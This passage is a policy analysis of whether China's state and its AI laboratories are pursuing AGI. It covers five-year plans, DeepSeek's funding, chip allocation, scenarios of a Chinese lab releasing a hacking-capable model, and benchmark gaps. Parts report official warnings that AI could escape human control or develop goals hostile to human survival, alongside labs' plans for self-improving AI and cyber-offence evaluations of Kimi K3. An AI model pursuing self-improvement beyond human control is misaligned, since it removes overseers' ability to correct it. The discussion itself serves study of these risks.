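ChinaTalk concludes that if Liang had hoped to win Li over to AGI, he failed, though neither man has said publicly whether the subject came up. It points to the March work report, which repeated the previous year's AI+ initiative, called for "the extensive application of large AI models" and mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers. It also notes that at the meeting with Xi, the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Around the same time, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who runs the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not "blindly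 follow trends" or compete internationally without restraint.

Companies have had more success in getting rules changed. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the internet regulator, the CAC, revised the draft rules for generative AI that it published in April 2023. The draft required training data and outputs to be true, accurate and objective, a standard that no developer could meet. Scholars held round tables and proposed specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued in July, adopted many of the suggestions.

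This is better evidence of influence than either of Liang's meetings, because the text from before and after the lobbying is public. But the companies were only asking officials to drop a requirement, at a time when the government badly wanted growth. A founder who wanted tens of thousands of scarce chips for research that had no customers would be asking other firms and ministries to go without them.

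### Researchers' vocabulary in national plans

Scientists can also influence state plans through the terms they promote. Institutes and journalists repeat a term from a scientist's speeches, and officials who need language for a plan adopt it. Researchers can then cite the term in funding applications. Qian thinks this has happened with the Five-Year Plan's reference to "swarm intelligence" (群体智能). Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, had described in a 2025 speech on AGI how swarms of agents create such intelligence. Qian also traces the plan's pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models to Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who in 2024 called "the fusion of generalist and expert" (通专融合) a pathway to AGI.

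Neither term clearly came to the state from a firm. The State Council's 2017 plan had already listed *qunti zhineng*, in the same four characters, as a kind of AI that China should develop, so drafters in 2026 could have copied it from there. The contrast between general and specialised AI appeared in *People's Daily* in 2023, a year before Zhou's remark, and later in ministry documents.

Zhou wanted a single system with both broad ability and expert skill because he thought that combination would lead to AGI. The plan instead asks for "parallel advancement" of general-purpose models and industry-specific ones, which are separate products for different customers. If the drafters did borrow from Zhou, they left out his reason for proposing the combination.

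"Recursive self-improvement" would be a better test, because in early 2026 even MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute were not using the term for their own work. By November, laboratory leaders were discussing it openly, according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the phrase appeared in a ministry's funding guide, it would be much easier to trace to the laboratories than "swarm intelligence" is.

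### Cities that commit before the centre

City governments can test a policy before the central government adopts it, and the Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai normally sit on the Politburo, where they can argue for policies their cities have tried. In its measures of May 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore new paths to AGI, 34 months before the national plan included a similar clause.

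The Politburo stressed *tongyong rengong zhineng* at its April 2023 meeting, a few weeks before the city of Beijing acted. The city's officials were probably responding to the leadership and giving its phrase a more ambitious meaning than the leaders had specified. Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI initiatives, but ChinaTalk found that the details of the local policies still favoured uses such as government services and self-driving cars.

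Orders normally go down from Beijing to the provinces. Singer and Sheehan give the example of Liaoning, a northeastern province with a lot of heavy industry, which responded to AI+ by promising an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. It planned to build the sector around factories in Shenyang and technology companies in Dalian. A provincial official can meet such a target and report it to Beijing, but there is no equivalent way to report progress towards AGI.

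Another difficulty with mobilising through cities is that each wants the laboratories and data centres within its own borders, so the more cities adopt AGI as a goal, the more widely they are likely to scatter the chips.

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's 2026 funding round tested whether the state would invest in a company that openly pursued AGI. According to a summary in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), the Chinese press reported on 9 May that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was negotiating to lead the round, in what would be its first public investment in a Chinese developer of language models. The fund, known as the Big Fund, exists to build up the country's chip industry. The summary gives US$45 billion as the size of the round, but that was probably the company's valuation, since DeepSeek raised far less.

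Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported on 18 June that Liang had led DeepSeek's funding round himself, so the Big Fund did not lead it. Outside institutions, including the national AI industry fund, supplied about 30 billion yuan. The Big Fund's third phase helped set up the AI fund in 2025, so some money from the chip fund may have reached DeepSeek indirectly.

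The deal valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion), including the new money. If all investors paid the same price, the outside investors together own about 7.5% of the company, and the state fund owns only part of that. Liang kept full voting control, according to ETO's summary of another Chinese report. One of Jiang's sources linked Liang's decision to lead the round to his commitment to AGI, since leading it ensured that he would keep steering the company after outsiders invested.

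A state shareholder could still help spread Liang's goal within the government. Its staff would see DeepSeek's results before the public did, and their own record would depend partly on the company's success. They would therefore have a reason to speak up for DeepSeek when ministries decide who may import chips. This is plausible, but no public evidence yet shows that it has happened. The fund could also tell the company what officials want on publication or customers.

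The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme of January 2025 is a reason not to read too much into such ties. ChinaTalk reports that the chief executive of Zhipu and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory shared the leading roles at the launch with the chairmen of the bank and China Mobile. Zhipu and the Shanghai laboratory were both working towards AGI, but the programme was mostly about other things, including robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials.

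### What happened after earlier shocks

A sudden demonstration of what AI can do may influence China's leaders more than any adviser. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, worries that China could take up the goal of AGI late and have to pay more to catch up.

| Event | What Beijing did next | Interval | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016; the White House published its own AI strategy that October |
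| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | Politburo stresses *tongyong rengong zhineng*, April 2023 | 5 months | A weak economy that needed new industries |
| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | 3 months | Study sessions take place regularly |
| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | AI+ opinions, August 2025 | 7 months | Officials had been promoting AI+ since 2024 |
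| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | Five-Year Plan with its AGI clause, March 2026 | 14 months | The plan was due in 2026 anyway |

These intervals cannot show that an event caused the policy that followed it. The ministries' 2016 plan came out only two months after AlphaGo's victory, so officials were probably already working on AI before the match. ChinaTalk finds AI+ in the 2024 work report, and Singer and Sheehan date its announcement to the leadership's economic conference later that year. Both dates are before R1, so R1 can't have given officials the idea, though it may have made them more confident about the initiative.

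The Five-Year Plan is the most interesting of these cases because only its date is fixed in advance. Lawmakers would have adopted a plan in March 2026 even if DeepSeek had never existed, but nobody outside the drafting process can say yet whether that plan would have included a clause on AGI.

### Why DeepSeek's success led to applications

Chinese officials reacted to R1 mainly by using it. Singer and Sheehan report that doctors consulted DeepSeek's models on treatment plans, hotel groups used them for customer service and officials used them to search for missing people. Even indebted local governments and state-owned enterprises hurried to adopt them. ChinaTalk noted DeepSeek features in products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

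Local officials had reason to adopt R1 rather than fund DeepSeek's research. R1 was finished and free to download, so a county government could have something to show its superiors within weeks. Paying for DeepSeek's next experiment would have cost more and brought the county no credit. Singer and Sheehan saw the same rush after the 2017 plan, when local officials bought and promoted AI applications to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities.

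The authorities increased their control over DeepSeek. By mid-2025, officials in Zhejiang, its home province, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as a state secret.

Singer and Sheehan think this is part of a longer pattern in which China's leaders loosen the rules and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, regulators fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT had exposed a gap with the United States and growth had fallen to 3.1%, and officials became much more accommodating to AI developers.

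After R1, China's leaders felt confident about the country's position in AI while the economy was still weak, a combination that Singer and Sheehan had not seen since 2017. The two researchers did not predict which would shape policy more. Neither seems to have dominated since then, as Beijing has promoted AI widely while restricting the people who build it.

Beijing paid more attention to building AI after AlphaGo and after ChatGPT, both foreign achievements. Officials responded to R1, a Chinese achievement, with wider use and closer supervision. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that an American breakthrough would be more likely than a Chinese one to make AGI a national project.

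Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a fourth example. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software by itself, alarmed officials in Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint (2026). In August 2026 Z.ai claimed to have matched Mythos. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that they would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, in an effort called the "Touch High Project".

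Officials had asked for a particular skill, not AGI. But Mythos is a general model, and a laboratory trying to equal it would probably need better coding, reasoning and long-running agents, much of which Z.ai wants for its own purposes. Demand for better cyber defence could therefore bring in money for research that leads towards AGI, even if no official endorsed that goal. This may be the most realistic route, although the claim that Z.ai matched Mythos comes from Z.ai itself, and it isn't clear what form the official pressure took.

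### Fear as a reason to race or to restrict

State Security Minister Chen Yixin gave one of Beijing's most detailed accounts of AI's dangers on 13 September 2026, in the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace*. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes and social media bots to spread political rumours, and that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data and trade secrets. He also warned that AI was getting better at finding flaws in systems and writing software to exploit them. He said all this could threaten China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security".

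Most of these fears are about what other people might do with AI, and they can justify opposite policies. Officials worried about rumours would want tighter control of chatbots at home, while those worried about foreign hackers would want the strongest possible Chinese models. Chen also accused countries with an advantage in AI of using national security as an excuse for technology controls, which is an argument for China to build its own technology.

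Fu Xiaoqiang heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research centre with links to the intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that, in a front-page article on 26 November in the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, he called for faster legislation on AI and stronger central leadership by the Party. He also wanted less dependence on foreign technology, more security research and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

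The fear that AI itself might escape human control has also gained ground in official publications. In February 2026, *People's Daily* interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence (People's Daily, 2026). He doubted that the usual method of training models on human feedback would keep a superintelligent system in line with people's wishes. He said he would rather slow down a little and lay a firm foundation for safety than rush into danger. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carried the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

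In July *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, ran a commentary under a pen name titled "Let technology always be a human tool", which Sinocism translated. The journal's 16 November issue went much further. According to jacquesthibs, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

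The original Chinese phrase was *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as a burst of intelligence. The article did not call for slower development, and it may reflect the journal's view rather than a change in policy. *Qiushi* is highly influential within the Party, but publication there does not give ministries instructions to carry out.

The warning in *Qiushi* could still strengthen the case for mobilisation, because only someone who thinks AI may become extremely powerful has reason to fear that it will threaten human survival. ChinaTalk's imaginary believer in a Chinese AGI race makes the same point about Chinese experts who discuss such risks. Leaders who accepted the warning would also accept half of that case, that very powerful AI could arrive. They might respond by restricting the laboratories, or they might decide that the safest course was for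 the Party to control such a system before anyone else had one.

Influential Chinese scientists disagree about which response is right. According to TASS, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that vague fears should not hold back development. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their designed limits or change their own goals. Those restrictions would cover much of what Tang Jie now wants to build.

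A *New York Times* opinion article of 23 November predicted that China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* called the prediction a work of fiction and cited the AI+ initiative as proof that China's policy is well considered. Global Times is owned by the Party and would defend government policy in any case, so its denial is weak evidence. Chinese regulators have cracked down on successful technology companies before, which makes the prediction more plausible than Global Times suggests.

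Fear could also lead to an international agreement. Donald Trump said on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Such an agreement would give Chinese officials another reason to supervise their laboratories closely, but it would not by itself determine how ambitious those laboratories are allowed to be.

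### Signs that AGI has become a mobilised goal

ChinaTalk suggested in early 2025 that a radical concentration of resources, together with a change in official tone, could signal a shift towards AGI. The signs below are listed from strongest to weakest. A sign is stronger if it would be harder to explain as Beijing only promoting industry or keeping order. Qian expects any Chinese push to concentrate on AI that learns from the physical world, so a national project to build robots with human-level general ability should count as much as a software project with the same aim.

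1. **The Party centre puts a senior leader in charge of AGI, with power over ministries and companies.** This had not happened by December 2026. The NDRC coordinates AI+, and Ding's commission is responsible for science and technology as a whole.

2. **Officials gather the best chips in a few very large clusters and assign them to chosen laboratories.** No such assignment is public. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found China's chips spread over many small clusters, a good number of them underused. ETO lists a Chinese press report from June 2026 of a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan (about US$300 billion) on national computing infrastructure. The plan requires 80% domestic sourcing, which protects the chip industry at some cost to laboratories that want the fastest hardware.

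3. **Beijing gives up something else it wants for the sake of AGI.** The obvious candidate is its policy of limiting Nvidia imports. It was still holding back large-scale approvals in November 2026, so this sign has not appeared.

4. **A central document sets a date, a budget or a test for AGI.** None has, and that includes the Five-Year Plan.

5. **The state commissions a laboratory to work on continual learning or automated AI research.** This has partly appeared. Officials pushed companies to match Mythos, and since October the rules have allowed the state to adopt a company's project as a national one. No known project of this kind has AGI as its aim.

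6. **Laboratories stop releasing their best models on official orders.** By December 2026 the government had restricted researchers' travel and proposed export controls on large models, but companies were still publishing weights. Secrecy would be ambiguous evidence in any case, because a government that only feared misuse or theft would want it too.

7. **State funds buy into laboratories that pursue AGI.** The national AI fund's small stake in DeepSeek is an example, though ordinary industrial policy is enough to explain it.

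8. **National plans and Party journals discuss AGI or an intelligence explosion.** Both have appeared, in March and November 2026. They are the easiest signs to produce, because an official can write the words without moving any money or chips.

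## Whose goal counts as China's goal

By December 2026 Beijing had given AI a great deal of support but had not made AGI a national project. What the United States should conclude depends on how much it can infer about Chinese companies from their government's priorities. Analysts have drawn two opposite conclusions, one from official documents and the other from founders' statements.

The argument from documents runs as follows:

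1. Central documents show what the Chinese state wants.
2. What the state wants decides what the laboratories build.
3. The state's wants change slowly and visibly.
4. A country that is not seeking AGI will not reach it soon.

So the United States need not plan for a Chinese AGI effort.

The argument from founders is shorter:

1. DeepSeek and several other firms sincerely seek AGI.
2. They have the means to build it.
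3. Their goals are in effect the state's goals.

So China is racing the United States to AGI.

Few people defend every step of either argument. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke come close to making the argument from documents in a 2025 essay for The Wire China. They write that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI", that most of its influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. They want Washington to use this opening to cooperate with Beijing on safety.

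Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that China's government did not seem to him convinced of AGI, and he thanked God for that. He did not expect this to last and feared what would happen if Beijing changed its mind late.

A 2026 essay in The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deploying AI means China is "not AGI-pilled". It cites two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, that shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories had fallen far behind. The essay could be right even if the Party centre has no AGI project. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI goes further and claims that China is determined to overtake American AI by 2030.

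### The argument from documents

Beijing's use of scarce chips suggests that the documents reflect its actual priorities. AI+ tells local officials all over the country to use AI in healthcare and manufacturing. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said that a government with five million leading chips that wanted its own Manhattan Project would probably not do this.

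China's government might publish documents that put applications first even if it were hiding an AGI project. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, Irene Zhang writes that China kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme highly classified in its early years. Under Mao it also built secret cities in the remote west to protect its defence industry. She thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a factory, because satellite images of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

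Zhang also argues that an AGI programme would be hard to keep secret. China has few star AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. Colleagues would probably notice if a large group of them stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs. Official documents are therefore decent evidence of the central government's main priorities, though a small secret programme remains possible.

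China's speeches to foreigners are less reliable evidence of its goals than its orders to officials. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suspects that Xi's praise of openness at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was meant to reassure a foreign audience. He compares it with Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, which came before China's economic coercion of South Korea, Japan and Australia. The AI+ opinions, by contrast, were instructions to Chinese officials.

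The inference from the state's goals to the laboratories' goals is much weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe a private-sector promotion law of April 2025 that promised companies stronger rights, and they read it as a sign that the state was relaxing its control. If they are right, the absence of AGI from the state's targets is even weaker evidence of what private laboratories are doing.

Z.ai's plans show the gap between the state and the laboratories. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing's vision of AI governance resists a kind of AGI in which models train themselves and create a superintelligent system beyond human control. That same summer, Tang Jie told his staff at Z.ai to spend two years on AI that improves itself. Officials may see no contradiction, since Tang presumably means to keep his system under control, but the project did not come from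 a state plan.

Defenders of the premise can answer that Beijing decides who may import chips. Officials can use this power to slow a lab down, but they have not used it to choose a lab's aims.

Ball and his host, Rob Wiblin, agreed that China could be dangerous if it suddenly came to believe in AGI and felt far behind. Such a sudden change would not fit the premise that Beijing changes course slowly and visibly. Beijing has reversed itself quickly before, when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy within a few weeks at the end of 2022 after defending it for almost three years. After recent AI shocks, new policy took three to sixteen months to appear, and none of it was a reversal on that scale.

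The premise has some support, because the Politburo could adopt AGI as a goal in an afternoon but would need much longer to gather the chips and people to pursue it. Outsiders might therefore get no warning of the decision, but they would probably get some warning of the project.

Much of the progress toward AGI comes from work that firms would do anyway, which weakens the last premise, that a country must seek AGI to reach it soon. Better coding agents sell well, and in the American theory they also speed up AI research. A country can also follow the leader closely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months. It also predicted that rivals would replicate AGI, and noted that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

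Someone could reply that a follower will be too late if the leader's AI starts improving itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the view behind this reply the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. On this view, the leader then develops weapons that can easily disable its opponents, perhaps including their nuclear forces, and stays ahead permanently.

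Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, points out that the strong version requires several assumptions to be true at once, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, beyond some point, the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He accepts that such a point may come. But anyone who uses the dominance doctrine to dismiss China as a follower must also accept that a lead of months could be decisive, in which case it is little reassurance that a Chinese laboratory is two or three months behind.

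### The argument from founders

The evidence that Liang Wenfeng sincerely aims for AGI is fairly strong, but it is much weaker for the other founders. Selena Xu said on the same podcast as Sheehan that Chinese companies were trying to make a profit rather than build AGI, and that she did not hear people in China talk about a machine god as they do in the Bay Area. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories define AGI practically, as "smart enough to do human work", rather than as something conscious or godlike.

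That practical definition is not very reassuring. A system smart enough to do human work would come close to AGI in the usual sense, and it would have the same effects on jobs, science and military planning whether or not its makers revered it.

The claim that the founders have the means is harder to defend. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. By early 2025 Microsoft had put US$14 billion into OpenAI, fourteen times what Alibaba had invested in Moonshot. Moonshot still trained a model that worried its American rivals. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said it had shattered the American illusion of pulling further ahead. A firm without enough computers to serve its customers may still have enough for one very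 good training run, but not for the many failed experiments that a new method usually needs.

China as a whole has more resources for building AGI than any one of its laboratories. ChinaTalk's imaginary sceptic estimated that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, a size that American companies were then building. The sceptic thought the chips stayed scattered because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. Only the state, or perhaps one of the large platforms, could now do so. Whether the founders have the means to pursue AGI therefore depends heavily on whether the state shares their goal.

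The best evidence that the state shares DeepSeek's goal is the company's new ownership. Asia Society describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned and says its valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on an expectation that the state will support its long-term success. But investors can expect a rescue that no official has promised. The state fund's stake is small, and Liang kept full voting control. Even a rescue would not mean that the state had adopted his goal, because governments rescue banks and airlines for reasons unrelated to their executives' ambitions.

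The argument from founders is right that the state would not have to share Liang's goal to take what he built. Officials could see what a model can do before deciding to demand it.

### Is there a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Loke do describe a real race to AGI, but among American companies that use the threat of a Chinese AGI to ask for power plants, copyrighted data and freedom from state regulation.

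Commercial motives make the companies' claims less trustworthy but not false. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some companies believe their claims and others exaggerate them. Looking at conduct, they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public Chinese behaviour that suggests a sprint to superintelligence. Beijing has since limited researchers' travel and proposed export restrictions, which somewhat weakens the point about controls, but these measures are still far from the secrecy around a bomb programme.

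Ball's less accusing explanation is that the two countries think they are in different races. He thinks the obsession with general intelligence comes from English-speaking culture and also suits American strengths in cloud computing and finance. China, he says, cares about language models but seems more interested in robots, self-driving cars and cheap sensors, which it can mass-produce. This description fits AI+ well but DeepSeek badly, since Liang has put robots last.

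Part of the dispute arises because "race" can mean either trying to reach AGI first or speeding up in response to American progress. There is little evidence that the Party centre wants to reach AGI first, but there is good evidence of some speeding up, since officials pressed companies to match Anthropic's Mythos after its release. Rendall and colleagues warn that speeding up could turn into a race to reach AGI first if China's leaders come to believe the American story and feel compelled to compete.

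### Three questions in place of one

ChinaTalk objected in early 2025 that asking whether China is racing to AGI "assumes a monolith where none exists". Qian's advice to specify whom one means by China avoids this problem but leaves many candidates. Answering three narrower questions shows which of them matters at a given moment.

Starting the work means bringing together researchers, money and chips without needing anyone else's approval. A Chinese laboratory can do this for research on a new training method, but only the state or a large platform could do it for a training run far beyond what any laboratory can afford.

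An official with the legal power to halt a project may not know that it exists, or may learn what a model can do only after its release. So who tests a model, and when, matters as much as who can order a halt.

Whoever holds the trained weights of an AGI system would control who may use it. That could be the company that trained it, or a ministry that demanded a copy. Once the weights are public, nobody controls who uses them.

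Answering these questions doesn't require agreeing on a definition of AGI or guessing what Xi believes. Each answer can also name a different body, which isn't possible when the question is what China wants.

### A laboratory gets there first

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's staff wrote three versions of a story about an invented model, GLM 6, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model can break into well-defended computer systems, and Z.ai trains it before the Party centre has decided what to do about such models.

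In one scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. A few days later, security experts find that the model can discover unknown software flaws, as Mythos can, but nobody can withdraw the weights. Beijing hesitates because Chinese networks are now exposed, while Z.ai is becoming one of the country's most valuable companies. The government settles for stricter checks on every later model.

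In another scenario, Z.ai tests the model before release, realises what it has made and goes to the internet regulator, the CAC. Ministries and large state firms such as State Grid get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws to exploit abroad. Officials then keep evaluating it for months because none of them wants to be responsible for releasing it. The public eventually gets a heavily restricted version.

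In the third scenario, new rules have already forced companies to give the government exclusive early access to their models. The security services see what Z.ai's model can do before anyone else and keep the full version. Z.ai sells a weakened version, and rival laboratories have to give Z.ai some of their computing power.

In all three stories, Z.ai starts the work whatever the Party thinks of AGI. The outcome then depends on who tested the model before release. Zakaria writes that the Chinese government does not seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and that Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny. His colleague Lily Ottinger adds that everyone with the expertise to brief the leadership also has a stake in the industry. A regulator that relies on these people could learn of a danger late or hear it played down.

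The writers disagreed about which scenario was most likely. Schneider gave the staged release 65%, Zakaria gave it and the immediate release 45% each, and Ottinger put the staged release slightly ahead. Zhang thought it most likely that the state would seize the model, at 45%, while none of the others gave that more than 20%. These are guesses, but they come from people who follow Chinese regulators closely, and their disagreement suggests that Beijing's response is hard to predict.

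Events since July give some support to the story of an immediate release. Chinese companies were still publishing model weights in December, four months after Z.ai claimed to have matched Mythos. But there are also signs of tighter regulation. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. DigiChina's *Forum* identifies Xi's speech on 17 July as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

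### The Party moves first

Suppose instead that an American laboratory announces that its AI is doing most of its research. The Politburo responds by making AGI a national project, but no Chinese laboratory has the chips to attempt it.

If the central government adopted AGI as its goal, China's aim would be clear, but little would change at once. The government could order work to begin, and it would then have to find the hardware. The obvious source is the data centres that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent use to serve customers. Taking their chips would damage the services that AI+ depends on. Provinces that had built their own computing centres would have reason to delay.

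Imports might be quicker. The H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips each. Beijing could let them in with one decision, if they were still available and Washington did not intervene. Installing them and getting so many to work together would take months.

Chips alone would not produce a new method, and Schneider thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce this kind of breakthrough. The most likely arrangement is probably the one Zhang imagined for Z.ai, in which the state partly absorbs an existing laboratory instead of building a new one. The researchers would still choose most of the experiments.

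Stopping the project would be hard for anyone inside China, since the order would have come from the top. Washington could slow it by tightening controls on chips and rented computing. The Party centre would also have much more control over the result than in the GLM 6 stories, because it would presumably forbid publication from the start.

The two cases show why China's goals are a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could surprise everyone even if its country did not want AGI or had not decided, while a country openly committed to AGI might need years to produce anything.

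### The same questions in the United States

A Chinese analyst who applied the argument from documents to the United States in 2025 would have badly underestimated the American effort to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the second Trump administration more sceptical about AGI and superintelligence than its predecessor, and more concerned with keeping the world dependent on American technology. In 2024 a congressional commission had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the government did not create one. Meanwhile, American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to pursue AGI.

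Inferring a state's goal from what its AI founders say would also have misled an analyst studying the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI has warned that the United States must beat China to AGI, yet in December 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Ball, who worked in the White House for five months, thinks the president is not especially interested in beating China and wants a lasting deal with it.

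Not everyone in the laboratories wanted to go faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that roughly 1,300 employees, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories, signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. But the administration cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate.

In the United States, private companies can therefore start work on AGI with private money, and they have not needed the president to want it. China is similar, but American companies are far richer and can attempt much larger training runs.

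In 2026, after Mythos, the White House created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", according to ChinaTalk. Beijing had by then required licences for public chatbots for three years, but mainly to check their political content. Washington may now screen models for dangerous capabilities more strictly than Beijing does, the reverse of what most people would expect.

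The countries differ most in their control over the resulting models. The leading American laboratories generally keep their best weights on their own servers, so a company can withdraw a dangerous model and a government can order it to. Chinese laboratories have mostly published theirs, and published weights can't be withdrawn. If a Chinese company did keep a model secret, however, the Party could probably obtain it more easily than the White House could obtain one from an American company. A government that obtains a model may still struggle to use it. Ball, who has worked in government, said that the American military's problem was how to use current AI at all, because it did not cooperate closely enough with the leading laboratories.

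## Which actor's goals matter for which US decision

US officials make specific decisions, such as whether to license a shipment of chips, test a new model or open talks, and a different Chinese actor matters for each. Several of these decisions depend mostly on what Chinese laboratories can already do, so it helps to know how far they are behind American ones.

### How far behind Chinese models are

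The most careful measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (sets of test problems) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

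CAISI used a method from school testing to convert scores into a lag in months. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The American model that performed most like V4 Pro was OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

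DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose those tests, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included problems that are not public. On one set of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97%, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work because developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't check them.

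Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with American models in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But newer models pushed K3 from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

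K3 was also much weaker at hacking than at coding. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models averaged 28.5. The testers did not convert these results into a lag in months.

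Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI, in its work on hacking, put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. These figures cover open models in general, not just Chinese ones, but the strongest open models are now mostly Chinese.

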